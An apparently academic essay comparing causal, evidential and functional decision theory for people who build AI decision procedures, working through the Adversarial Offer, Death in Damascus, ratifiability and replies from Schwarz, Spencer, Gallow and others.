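The agent's probabilities that each box holds $3 add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be 50% or higher. That box has an expected value of at least $1.50, or $0.50 after the $1 price, whatever the agent believes about the seller. Declining is worth $0, so the agent buys a box.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that the seller predicted B1 and a 40% chance that she predicted B2. It then thinks B2 is 60% likely to hold the money and expects to gain $0.80 by buying it. But choosing B2 is evidence that the seller predicted B2. CDT ignores this evidence because the choice can't change what she did yesterday. Once the agent has paid, it takes its choice into account and agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty and worth $0.75 on average. It could foresee this change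 of mind before paying. An EDT agent considers the evidence from the start, expects to lose $0.25 on either box, and declines.

### How accurate the seller has to be

The figure of 75% is only for convenience. A CDT agent will take one of the two boxes, so a seller who picks at random which box to leave empty will be right half the time. Suppose she does a little better and is right with probability ½ + ε, and that she uses a prize of *x* dollars instead of $3. The agent values its favourite box at *x*/2 or more, so it buys if *x* is above $2. The box it takes holds the prize with probability ½ − ε, so she makes a profit if (½ − ε)*x* is less than the $1 she charged. Both conditions hold when

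$$2 < x < \frac{2}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

For any ε above zero, the seller can set a prize that leads the agent to expect a gain while she profits on average. If she is right 55% of the time and charges $1 per bet, any prize between $2 and about $2.22 works. With a prize of $2.10, the agent expects to gain at least 5 cents per bet, but the seller pays out only 0.45 × $2.10 = $0.945 on average and keeps 5.5 cents of each dollar.

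| Seller's accuracy | The prize must be between | Seller's average profit on a $2.02 prize |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | $2 and $2.04 | $0.01 |
| 55% | $2 and $2.22 | $0.09 |
| 75% | $2 and $4 | $0.50 |
| 99% | $2 and $100 | $0.98 |

People are often this predictable even when it harms them. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the scheme to rock-paper-scissors, in which most players fall into patterns that an opponent can exploit. They mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

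### Paying to avoid one's own choice

A causalist might say that the buyer has lost money only on average, and that CDT and EDT disagree about how to calculate averages. By CDT's calculation at the time, the purchase was a good bet. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore extend the scheme so that the buyer is certain to lose money.

The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer will face the two boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. She doesn't try to predict whether the buyer will accept, and the buyer cannot commit on Monday to a choice on Tuesday.

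On Monday, a CDT agent forecasts its Tuesday choice as it would any other future event. It knows that it will buy a box, though perhaps not which one, and that the box will have only a 25% chance of holding $3. It therefore expects to lose $0.25 on Tuesday (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25). Losing $0.20 is better, so it pays. The agent knew all along that refusing both offers would cost nothing.

The seller has to charge the fee before the sale. If she sold the box first and then offered to undo the sale for a fee, an agent that foresaw this might not buy the box. The seller also doesn't need to know more than the buyer. A third party could make the predictions and fill the boxes, and she could sell them without looking inside.

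Paying on Monday is sensible for an agent that will use CDT on Tuesday. Even an EDT agent would pay if it knew it would be using CDT by then. The problem is what CDT recommends on Tuesday, so a builder who responded by teaching the system to refuse cancellation fees would leave it with the larger expected loss.

### Why this matters more to a builder than Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's predictor gives away up to a million dollars and gets nothing in return, so nobody is likely to make a CDT system that offer. Someone could therefore think that taking one box is rational and still be content with a CDT system. The Adversarial Offer, by contrast, pays whoever sets it up. If CDT systems handle money, other people have a reason to look for them and make them this kind of offer.

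A seller who has the code of a deterministic program can run it first to see how it will choose. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studied games in which each player's move is a program that receives the opponent's source code as input. It found that language models, which wrote the programs, developed strategies that parse the opponent's code and adapt to it. A short program is much easier to analyse than the neural network that wrote it, so the finding bears most directly on systems that trade or negotiate through scripts. Against a large model, a seller would probably have to run a copy or study a record of its past choices, but she needs to predict its choices only slightly better than chance.

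The seller can also repeat the sale. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) includes a similar scheme among the weaknesses of advanced AI, in which a CDT agent keeps playing a game it can't win because each round looks profitable at the time. If a company runs thousands of copies of the same agent, a seller who can predict one of them can probably predict the rest.

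A strong practical reason to put resistance to exploitation first is that other people profit by creating the situations in which an exploitable system fails. Most other failures of a decision procedure do harm only if the relevant situation happens to arise. This reason is weaker for a system that has no dealings with strangers, such as a planner that schedules instruments in a laboratory.

### Replies on behalf of CDT

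Oesterheld and Conitzer set out five replies that a supporter of CDT could make. The most convincing, if it worked, would be that nobody can set the trap, perhaps because a CDT agent is always too hard to predict. But the trap works at any accuracy above 50%, so the agent would have to be completely unpredictable. A deterministic program with published code can clearly be predicted, and it would be strange to conclude that such a program can't follow CDT. An agent could escape the basic scheme by tossing a coin whose outcome the seller can't predict, but orthodox CDT never gives it a positive reason to do so.

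Neal defends CDT, but he thinks someone could stage a real Newcomb problem with present-day technology, so his view gives little support to the impossibility reply. The Adversarial Offer is somewhat harder to stage because the buyer profits whenever the prediction is wrong, and so has a reason to choose unpredictably that someone facing Newcomb's boxes lacks.

One could grant that the trap is possible but deny that it matters, because CDT was never meant for such cases. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this reply to complaining that someone has tested a car underwater. They think few decision theorists will want to give it, because the trap closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT at its best. We would also need another theory for predictable agents, which they take to include programs. A builder can use a modest version of the reply by checking whether the system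 will ever meet anyone who gains from predicting it.

Another option is to accept that CDT agents pay and to defend the payment. Causalists already accept that a CDT agent changes its mind in Newcomb's problem, and explain that it can influence the prediction only before the scan. That explanation doesn't apply in the Monday case, because the seller has already made her prediction on Sunday. The only relevant change between Monday and Tuesday is that the agent goes from forecasting Tuesday's choice to making it. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility, which CDT is a way of doing, rely on sure losses of this kind. It would be odd to accept those arguments but reject the same reasoning when it counts against CDT.

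Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, answers that the Adversarial Offer argument attacks the wrong version of CDT. The buyer in that argument acts on the probabilities it had before it began to deliberate. Schwarz thinks an option should have the highest expected utility at the time of choice, when the agent takes its own inclinations into account. No option in the Adversarial Offer is ratifiable in this sense, so Schwarz's agent can't rationally settle on any of them and stays undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the agent picks a box that has a 50% chance of holding $3 and gains $0.50 on average, while the EDT agent gains nothing.

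If she can foresee it, no choice is stable. Schwarz finds it intuitively better not to buy, but can also understand someone who says the norms of rationality "fall silent" here. On this view, paying the $0.20 is reasonable protection for someone who expects to do something stupid on Tuesday.

This has some force as a defence of CDT as a norm, since a theory that forbids the purchase can't be blamed for it. It helps a builder much less, because a program has to output something even when the norms give no guidance, and the seller can read whatever rule determines that output. The builder would need to add an instruction to decline in such cases, and would do so to resist exploitation, since CDT gives no reason to add it.

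Schwarz is more troubled by a case from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. The agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one (A for B, B for C, C for A). A reliable predictor has foreseen which box the agent will end up with, and has put nothing in it, $100 in the next one, and a debt of $100 in the one after that.

Suppose the agent has taken A. If it is going to keep A, then A probably holds nothing and B holds $100, so swapping for $60 would gain $40. If it is going to swap, then B probably holds nothing and A holds the debt, so swapping costs $60 and keeping A would cost $100. Swapping looks better on either supposition. A CDT agent therefore swaps whichever box it starts with, and always loses $60 if the predictor never errs. An EDT agent keeps its box and breaks even. Indecision doesn't help the CDT agent at the second stage, because swapping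 is a stable choice. Schwarz replies that the case is like Newcomb's problem, with the predictor filling the boxes less generously for CDT agents. That may be right, but the agent could still have avoided the loss by keeping its box.

### Modifying CDT or giving it up

A causalist who takes these losses seriously can try to repair the theory while keeping causal dominance. One partial repair is to choose among whole policies. On Monday the agent could cancel the sale, buy B1, buy B2, or turn down everything, and turning down everything is certain to beat cancelling by $0.20. An agent that evaluates policies on Monday therefore won't pay the fee, but it may still buy a box on Tuesday, and choosing among policies makes no difference in the original one-day offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer also imagine that the buyer's wife answers the Monday offer. The couple share a decision theory, beliefs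 and a bank account. If both use standard CDT, she pays the $0.20, and it isn't clear whose policy the couple should be evaluating.

Another repair gives the agent a set of probability distributions instead of one and has it judge each option by the distribution that makes that option look worst. If one distribution in the set gives B1 a 25% chance of holding money and another gives B2 the same chance, buying either box has a worst-case expected value of −$0.25, so the agent declines. The agent still follows causal dominance in Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes because every distribution makes two-boxing worth exactly $1,000 more. But because it applies the worst-case rule everywhere, it will also turn down good bets from people who aren't trying to predict it.

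Another repair could be to change the agent's beliefs about where it is. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) suppose that the agent may be a simulation run by the predictor. If it gives this a 50% chance in Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than two-boxing by CDT's standard. They extend the idea to predictors who don't simulate anyone, and prove that under certain conditions the policies CDT then allows include the one that looked best in advance. CDT may also allow other policies, so the agent might not pick the best one.

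The conditions also exclude some cases that would worry a builder. Cooper and colleagues let the agent randomise, because their version of CDT works badly without it. They also require the predictor's behaviour to vary smoothly with the agent's policy. A seller who empties both boxes at the first sign of randomising violates this requirement. Cooper and colleagues show that when the dependence is abrupt, there are cases that no reasonable theory of where the agent is can handle.

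The remaining reply is to give up causal dominance. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the Adversarial Offer "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT", and they name EDT as the obvious replacement. But EDT is also vulnerable, in a case Soares and Fallenstein call Evidential Blackmail. An AI system that trades shares assigns a 0.4% chance to a rumoured scandal being real, in which case it will lose $150 million. A researcher known for honesty has the system's source code and finds out whether the rumour is true. The researcher then sends a message demanding a smaller sum only if either the scandal is real or the system will pay, but not both.

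Paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal, but an EDT agent that has received the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses only the payment, while if it refuses, the scandal is real and it loses $150 million. So it pays, and the researcher, who can foresee this, sends the message whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time. A CDT agent would refuse. Anyone who rejects CDT because sellers can exploit it should therefore be just as worried about EDT. An FDT agent passes both tests. It refuses to pay the researcher because an agent that refuses gets the message only in the 0.4% of cases where the scandal is real.

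### Spencer's two rooms

Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* reaches a similar verdict on CDT without relying on exploitation. A decision "guarantees" a sum if the agent knows that some particular option would yield it, and "forces" a sum if the agent knows that every option would. Spencer's Guaranteed Principle holds that a rational agent always strictly prefers a decision that guarantees a sum to one that forces a smaller sum. The principle is based on the idea that a rational agent never prefers to have fewer options. For example, a rational agent should like choosing between $40 and some other things at least as much as simply being handed the $40.

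Spencer uses a case in which an agent may take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two opaque boxes, A and B, which contain $100 between them. A reliable predictor called the Frustrater has put the whole $100 in B if he expected the agent to take A, and in A if he expected it to take B. If he expected it to take the envelope, he has put $50 in each box. Whatever probabilities a CDT agent assigns, its expected values for the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one of them is $50 or more. The agent therefore takes a box instead of the envelope, and usually finds it empty.

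Suppose the agent first chooses between two rooms. In Room 1 it gets $35, and in Room 2 it faces the Frustrater. A CDT agent knows that in Room 2 it would take a box, which would almost certainly be empty, so it chooses Room 1. It could make the same choice even if it trusted the Frustrater's prediction less. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that he expected it to take the envelope, and otherwise an 80% chance that it will pick the empty box, Room 2 is worth 0.2 × $50 + 0.8 × 0.2 × $100 = $26 to it, which is still less than $35. But the agent could be sure of $40 in Room 2 by taking the envelope, and it can get only $35 in Room 1, so choosing Room 1 violates the principle. Spencer faults what the agent would do in Room 2, because a rational agent wouldn't need to avoid a room to keep itself from choosing badly there. He accepts that choosing Room 1 is wise for an agent that knows it would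 take a box in Room 2.

As Spencer says, the principle applies only to perfectly rational agents. An agent that expects to make mistakes may do well to avoid having more options. Builders deal only with imperfect systems, so they can't treat every preference for fewer options as a fault. A planner that pays $5 to avoid a choice may be correctly predicting that it would handle that kind of choice badly.

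Spencer does not think that being exploitable over time proves an agent irrational. In a case he adapts from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, a transparent box holds $10. An opaque box holds $50 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, or a debt of $50 if she expected it to take both. Before looking inside, the agent must bet either that she was right, to win $25 or lose $75, or that she was wrong, to win $75 or lose $25.

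| Sequence | Opaque box holds $50 | Opaque box holds −$50 |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet she was right | $75 | −$125 |
| One box, bet she was wrong | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet she was right | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, bet she was wrong | $135 | −$65 |

The predictor is right much more than 75% of the time, so any sane theory recommends betting on her at the second stage. A CDT agent that foresees this, and thinks the opaque box is equally likely to hold $50 or a debt, values one-boxing at −$25 and two-boxing at −$15. It takes both boxes and is certain to lose $15, although another sequence of choices was certain to gain $25. Spencer compares the agent's earlier and later selves to two players in a prisoner's dilemma, each of whom chooses rationally and ends up worse off. The comparison doesn't justify the choice in Two Rooms, because by CDT's own estimates both selves would rather be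 in Room 2 taking a box than in Room 1.

Spencer may well be right about rationality, but if a system's choices were bound to lose $15 when another sequence would have gained $25, it matters little to the owner that each choice was defensible.

### How much the condition decides

A builder may accept all this and put resistance to exploitation first, but it is much less clear how far that narrows the choice of procedure, since even a useless program that refuses every offer can't be exploited.

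Resistance to exploitation is at least a better test than comparing earnings. Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024) describes a game in which EDT agents predictably earn less than agents following one version of CDT. The agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon who has predicted the agent's strategy but hasn't seen the coin then guesses how it landed. If the coin landed heads, "Up" pays 400 if the demon guesses tails and 40 if he guesses heads, while "Down" pays nothing. If it landed tails, "Up" pays 40 if he guesses heads and 28 if he guesses tails, while "Down" pays nothing if he guesses heads and 44 if he guesses tails.

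An EDT agent says "Up" on heads and "Down" on tails. This reveals the coin to the demon, so the agent gets 40 or 44, an average of 42. Gallow's version of CDT says "Up" both times, so the demon learns nothing about the coin and has to guess, and the average is (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127. If the prize were less than 60 instead of 400, the EDT agent would earn more, even though neither agent's choices would change. Weatherson concludes that a defender of EDT can't consistently use higher earnings as an argument for it, but leaves open whether defenders of theories such as FDT can. The EDT agent in this game doesn't count as exploited, because it never knowingly gives up anything it had.

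Even so, the condition leaves much undecided. Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, argue that "winning" gives very little guidance about which beliefs or decision procedures to adopt. If winning means avoiding dominated strategies, in the broad sense of never choosing something certain to be worse than an available alternative, a very wide range of procedures qualify. If it means doing what has worked in the past, it is either a poor stand-in for what we care about or depends on assuming that the future will resemble the past. They conclude that we also need principles that don't come from performance, such as Occam's razor or the principle of indifference (treating possibilities as equally likely when nothing favours one over another).

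Clifton and DiGiovanni give the example of an agent that uses a set of probability distributions. It works out which plans the whole set permits, using a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, and then picks one. They argue that such an agent is safe from sure losses, though it doesn't maximise expected utility under any one of those distributions. (Whether it must still act as if it maximised expected utility is a separate dispute.) It could choose among the permitted plans by looking at worst cases, or by preferring plans that respect moral constraints. This is partly good news for builders, because they can use a safety rule to make some of the agent's choices without opening it to exploitation.

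Readers disagreed in the comments beneath *Winning isn't enough*. One said that nobody, in academic decision theory or on the forum where the essay appeared, claims that avoiding dominated strategies is enough to settle what to do. That may be true, but a builder still needs to know that the condition ranked first can leave most choices to be decided by the second.

Another commenter asked whether the agent stays safe from exploitation if it works out its permitted plans afresh at each step. The answer was that it doesn't, unless it also rules out plans that look bad from some fixed earlier point of view. An agent that wants to be unexploitable over time therefore has to give weight to its past judgements, which is a large part of what dynamic consistency requires. This makes unexploitability stricter than it first appears, and less separate from dynamic consistency than a ranking of the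 two suggests.

Comparing whole plans also rules out more than comparing single acts. Suppose you can't tell whether a charity does more good than harm, so you can't rank giving it $1,000 above giving it nothing. A forthcoming report is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable. Giving $2,000 after a favourable report and nothing after an unfavourable one looks better than giving $1,000 regardless, even if the report would leave you unsure about the charity. One commenter used reasoning like this to argue that it is much harder to defend calling every plan equally permissible than every single act. The reply was that looking for information has side effects in practice, which can make it unclear again whether looking is better than not looking.

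Another comment defended winning as a guide in the cases that divide CDT from its rivals. Like supporters of FDT, the commenter holds that a strategy that looks dominated in a payoff table can win, because choosing it changes which situations the agent gets into. The commenter therefore thinks it more useful to ask which possibilities are real than to compare meanings of "winning". That question rules out possibilities only where someone is predicting the agent, and a causalist will deny that the choice changes anything even there. But those are the cases in which CDT agents lose money to the seller, whether or not causalists accept the argument.

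## The case for ratifiability

After paying for one box, the buyer in the Adversarial Offer immediately wishes it had taken the other. Some causalists think this kind of regret shows that the choice was bad. They accept ratificationism, the view that an act is rational only if it is ratifiable, meaning that the agent would not want to change its choice on learning what it had chosen.

The requirement comes from Richard Jeffrey, an evidentialist who was looking for a way to justify taking both of Newcomb's boxes. In 1983 he separated deciding on an act from carrying it out, because an agent can settle on one box and still reach for both. Let *D*ₐ be the event that the agent decides on act *a*. Then *a* is ratifiable if

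$$\mathbb{E}(V \mid \mathrm{Act}=a,\ D_a) \geq \mathbb{E}(V \mid \mathrm{Act}=b,\ D_a) \quad \text{for every available act } b$$

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that has decided to take only the opaque box expects $990,000 from doing so and $991,000 from taking both, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. An agent that has decided to take both boxes expects $11,000 from doing so and $10,000 from taking only the opaque box, so two-boxing is ratifiable.

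*Metatickles and Ratificationism* treats ratifiability as a conservative revision of evidential decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, it gives Jeffrey's answer, two-boxing, only if the predictor foresees the decision but not a last-second change of mind. If she foresees both, reaching for the second box after deciding to take only one is a sign that the opaque box is empty, so one-boxing is ratifiable.

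The causal version doesn't depend on this. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes causal expected utility as a sum over dependency hypotheses, which are complete accounts of how the things the agent cares about might depend on what it does. If *K* ranges over these hypotheses and *u*(*a*, *K*) is the utility of doing *a* when *K* is true, then *a* is ratifiable if

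$$\sum_K P(K \mid D_a)\, u(a,K) \geq \sum_K P(K \mid D_a)\, u(b,K) \quad \text{for every available act } b$$

The ratifiability test evaluates acts using beliefs that depend only on what the agent has decided, not on the act it goes on to perform. If one act causally dominates all the others, only that act can be ratifiable.

### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper's story *Death in Damascus* (1978) is the standard case in which no simple act is ratifiable. It is the same as the story told earlier, but without the option of Mount Olympus, so the agent can only stay in Damascus or ride to Aleppo. Suppose surviving is worth 10 and dying 0.

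| The agent's choice | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 10 |
| Damascus | 10 | 0 |

Let *q* be the agent's probability that Death is in Damascus. Riding to Aleppo is worth 10*q* and staying is worth 10(1 − *q*). If the agent settles on Aleppo, it has to conclude that Death is probably there, so *q* is near 0 and staying looks better. If it settles on Damascus, *q* is near 1 and Aleppo looks better.

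Suppose the agent can toss a fair coin whose outcome Death can't foresee, going to Aleppo on heads and staying on tails. Even if Death knows about the toss, he has to guess where the agent will end up, so *q* is ½ and each city is worth 5. Tossing is also worth 5, so an agent that has settled on tossing gains nothing by changing its mind. Game theorists call a choice that leaves the act to chance a mixed act. Here the even toss is the only ratifiable option.

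Causalists also describe how an agent could reason its way to this point. Suppose it starts out 70% inclined to stay in Damascus. If Death is very reliable, he is about 70% likely to be there, so Aleppo is worth about 7 and Damascus about 3. The agent shifts towards Aleppo, recalculates, and continues until it is equally inclined towards both cities and each is worth 5. Harper thinks the agent should then choose as if by tossing a coin. James Joyce thinks it may pick either city by any tie-breaking rule.

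The disagreement comes from an oddity in mixed acts. Gibbard observes in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies* that if a mixed act is rational, so is every act it might produce, and so is any other lottery among those acts. When both cities are worth 5, a 90–10 lottery between them is also worth 5. But if Death learned that the agent uses a 90–10 lottery, he would wait in the likelier city. The agent avoids this only by sticking to even odds, and by its own calculation it has no reason to.

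### Giving a machine a coin

In the Adversarial Offer, an agent that chooses a box by tossing a fair coin gains $0.50 on average if the seller can't predict the toss. Schwarz's undecided buyer gains the same amount when the seller can't predict which box it will take. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that tossing the coin is again the only ratifiable option.

Ratifiability also gives the agent a reason to randomise that orthodox CDT lacks. Suppose B1 always contains an extra cent. An orthodox CDT agent that thought the seller equally likely to have predicted either box would buy B1. An agent looking for a ratifiable option sees that settling on B1 would make B2 the better buy. It adjusts its inclinations until the boxes look equally good, which happens when it thinks there is a 50.17% chance that the seller predicted B1.

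A deterministic program can't generate a truly random coin toss on its own. Its "random" numbers usually come from a formula that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, so a seller who has both can predict the toss. The builder would need to connect the program to a physical source of randomness that outsiders can't read.

Even then, no option remains ratifiable if, as Oesterheld and Conitzer suppose, the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she expects the buyer to randomise. She can't tell how the coin will land, but she can predict the decision to toss it as well as any other. An agent that has settled on tossing should expect two empty boxes and prefer to keep its dollar, while one that has settled on declining should expect $3 in each box and want to buy.

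This version doesn't reliably make money for the seller, because an agent that thinks the seller probably expected a coin toss will think both boxes are probably empty and decline to buy. Oesterheld and Conitzer give the seller two ways around this. One is to watch the buyer and take the money out of the boxes if it tosses a coin. Tossing then causes the boxes to be empty, so a CDT agent values a random purchase at about −$1, never makes one, and faces the original offer again.

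The seller can also raise the prize. If the buyer thinks it 80% likely that both boxes are empty, its probabilities that each box holds money still add up to at least 20%. At least one of them is therefore 10% or more, so any prize above $10 will tempt the buyer. At $11, the seller profits if she is wrong less than one time in eleven. A ratificationist could insist that the agent must be able to hide even the fact that it is randomising. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that one might as well deny that Newcomb-like cases are possible.

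Death can spoil the mixed act in a similar way. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz lets an agent stay undecided but supposes that Death can foresee how the indecision will end. An undecided agent is then sure to die. Because it doesn't know where Death is, each city seems to offer a 50% chance of survival, so it prefers picking a city to staying undecided. Once it picks one, it prefers the other.

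Schwarz makes the problem worse by supposing that Death is always right about undecided agents but right only 60% of the time about agents that simply choose a city. Arguably, the agent should just choose a city and take the 40% chance of escaping, although neither city is ratifiable. Schwarz wants decision theory to provide "an instruction for building an ideal agent", but is unsure what the instruction should be in such cases. A builder who requires ratifiable acts will therefore need another rule for cases where no act is ratifiable.

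### Dicing with Death

Arif Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" (2014) uses the coin to argue against CDT. For a small fee Δ, a merchant in Damascus offers to toss a coin that even Death can't predict. The toss is worth 5 − Δ, and the two cities are worth 10*q* and 10(1 − *q*). These last two values add up to 10, so one city is always worth at least 5, and a CDT agent refuses the coin whatever it believes about Death.

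Requiring ratifiability doesn't help. An agent that has settled on buying the toss thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so it would rather ride to Aleppo without paying. An EDT agent buys the toss because it expects almost certain death in whichever city it chooses directly. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with a life worth $1,000,000 and a coin that costs $1, which the CDT agent refuses to buy even though it offers a 50% chance of survival.

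Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, accepts Ahmed's calculation but denies that buying the toss is the only rational choice. If the agent can randomise in its head, or flip a penny of its own, it has no reason to pay a merchant. If it can't, Lu doubts that Death could predict it so accurately. Statistics about the agent's past won't help Death, because the agent has never been in this situation. Simulating its deliberation will only take Death to the point where both cities look equally good, and from the agent's point of view what happens next is a matter of chance.

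Lu also compares two goalkeepers who each save 99% of penalty kicks. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the kick and leaves a small scar. The first goalkeeper watches the kicker's muscles before diving, so the gadget is worth using. The second picks a side when the kicker walks onto the pitch and then shuts his eyes, so Lu thinks the gadget only leaves a scar. Lu thinks Death is like the second goalkeeper, and that people want to buy the coin because they imagine the first.

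An evidentialist will answer that if the goalkeeper still saves 99% of shots with his eyes shut, the kicker has good reason to use the gadget. Lu's doubt about prediction is stronger, but it doesn't apply to software. When a deterministic program reaches a tie, some line of code breaks it, and anyone who can simulate the deliberation can also simulate that line. Lu concedes that a causalist who can't randomise for free will do badly if the case is possible, but blames the situation instead of the theory.

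If even a small cost makes a CDT agent refuse to randomise, a builder can't rely on the agent to protect itself that way. The builder would have to install the source of randomness and make the agent use it.

### Ratifiable acts that turn out badly

Sometimes several acts are ratifiable and one is much better than the others. Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* describes a choice between two boxes with identical contents. Each box holds $100 if a perfectly accurate predictor expected the agent to take the left one, and $10 if she expected it to take the right one. An agent that has decided on the right box believes that each box holds $10 and that it would gain nothing by switching, so taking the right box is ratifiable. Taking the left box is ratifiable for the same reason.

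An EDT agent would pay up to $90 to take the left box. Gallow's causalist thinks this wastes money, since the other box holds the same amount, and that anyone drawn to the left box is confusing control over what they will believe with control over what the boxes hold. Still, an owner whose system always takes the left box ends up with more money, and ratifiability gives the system no reason to take it.

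Sometimes the only ratifiable act is a bad one, as in a case Schwarz reports from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. An agent can open one of two boxes and be sure of at least a dollar, but whichever box it settles on, it would rather open the other. It can also leave both closed and receive one cent. If a predictor foresaw that choice, both boxes are empty, so an agent that has settled on the cent would not prefer to open a box.

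Schwarz's own version has higher stakes. The god Dionysos has probably predicted whether the agent will go to Aleppo, Damascus or Homs.

| The agent's choice | Predicted Aleppo | Predicted Damascus | Predicted Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

An agent that goes to Aleppo or Damascus loses about 1 and wishes it had gone to the other city. An agent that goes to Homs loses about 20 but would have lost 25 elsewhere, so only Homs is ratifiable. Schwarz says one could defend going to Homs the way two-boxers defend taking both boxes, but also considers allowing unratifiable acts in such cases.

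Gallow suggested a different rule in the comments beneath the post. The agent asks how much better each act would be than the alternatives if chosen, not just whether it would be best. Homs beats the other cities by 5 if the agent is going there, while Aleppo beats Homs by 9 if the agent is going to Aleppo, so the agent should choose Aleppo or Damascus. If the −25s were −30s, Homs would beat the others by 10, and the agent should go there instead. A builder could use this rule where no act is ratifiable, though by design the agent will sometimes wish to change the act it chooses.

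A designer who requires stable choices may also have to give up the sure-thing principle. Suppose your choice can't affect whether some event happens, and two acts are equally good if it doesn't happen. According to the principle, you should then rank the acts as you would if you knew the event would happen. Orthodox CDT satisfies the principle, but *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* argues that, given minimal assumptions, the principle leads to unstable choices.

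### Planning a choice and making it

Weatherson argues for ratificationism from a consistency principle, which applies when the agent faces only one real choice. If it is rational to decide in advance to do X on reaching that choice, then doing X must be rational when the agent gets there. The idea is that "What should I do if this turns out to be true?" and "This is true, so what should I do?" are the same question.

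The principle rules out EDT's behavior in the counterfactual mugging. Suppose the predictor has made her forecast but hasn't tossed the coin, and the agent's only choice is whether to pay $100 on tails. An EDT agent plans to pay, because it treats paying as a sign that she forecast payment. But when the coin lands tails, it refuses, contrary to its plan. A CDT agent plans to refuse and an FDT agent plans to pay, and both follow through, so both satisfy the principle. Weatherson therefore needs further assumptions to get from the principle to a form of causal ratificationism.

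He grants that breaking the principle leads to no money pump or sure loss, only to an alleged inconsistency. Some philosophers deny the inconsistency. They think the earlier question is about a whole gamble, part of whose value lies in outcomes that may never happen, while the later question is about what remains of it. A builder who cares mainly about losses has little reason to adopt the principle.

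Ratifiability itself does secure something for a designer. An agent that makes only ratifiable choices won't pay to reverse a decision when it reads the record of what it just decided, and it won't change its mind because someone shows it an accurate forecast of its choice. (Some learning algorithms can settle only on ratifiable policies, so a trained system may have the property without anyone asking for it.)

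But the test applies to a single deliberation, and an agent can pass it every time and still work against itself. In Gallow's three-box case from the previous section, swapping is ratifiable and the agent loses $60 by swapping. Two-boxing is also ratifiable, though before the scan the same agent would pay up to $979,000 to stop itself from two-boxing. Schwarz finds that under some forms of CDT, a plan can be rational to choose but not rational to carry out.

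## The case for act-level requirements

Schwarz, MacAskill and the philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog defend act-level requirements, which apply to the single choice in front of the agent. They think an agent should judge the options it has now by what it knows now, and that no gain in stability excuses taking an option it knows to be worse. They don't see a defect if a plan can be rational to choose but not to carry out, whereas anyone who ranks dynamic consistency first will.

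Schwarz gives the example of a blackmailer who, for a single payment of $1, will keep quiet about something that would ruin you if it came out. You are certain never to face anything like this again, so refusing would deter nobody. The blackmailer is extremely good at foreseeing who will pay, but not infallible. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. An FDT agent will refuse if the blackmailer's mistakes are rare enough, because agents who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant to someone who has already been blackmailed: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

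*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) presents a case against functional decision theory (FDT). Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates you to find out whether, thirty years after waking, you would painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. She is right 99.9% of the time and wakes only the people she expects to do it. Waking up is very good for you. Thirty years after waking, an FDT agent in your place would cut off the leg. Bentham's Bulldog objects that this can't make you more likely to be awake, because the chance of that is already 100%.

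This case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, except that the loss is a leg instead of $1,000 and nobody has made a promise. Someone who would pay the driver but keep the leg has to say which of these differences matters.

### The argument from causal dominance

Two-boxers usually defend their choice by appealing to dominance, but the principle has to be stated with care. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, start from a version that is clearly wrong. A moviegoer parks her car, and an extortionist demands $10. She has every reason to believe that he will smash her windshield, which would cost $1,000 to replace, unless she pays. Whether the windshield ends up whole or broken, she would rather have kept her $10. Not paying is therefore better in both cases, yet she should pay, because paying keeps the windshield whole.

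Causal dominance avoids the mistake by comparing options only across facts that the agent knows it can't influence. The moviegoer can influence the windshield, but Newcomb's agent can't influence what is in the opaque box. The argument for two-boxing then has two premises:

- It is never rational to choose an option that another option causally dominates.
- Taking both boxes causally dominates taking one, because it yields $1,000 instead of nothing if the opaque box is empty, and $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if it is full.

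The agent should therefore take both boxes. The argument doesn't depend on any probability, so the predictor's reliability makes no difference. A friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both, whatever she saw.

One-boxers still end up richer, but Spencer and Wells attribute this to how much money is in the room when each agent chooses. A one-boxer's room nearly always holds more than $1,000,000, while a two-boxer's nearly always holds $1,000.

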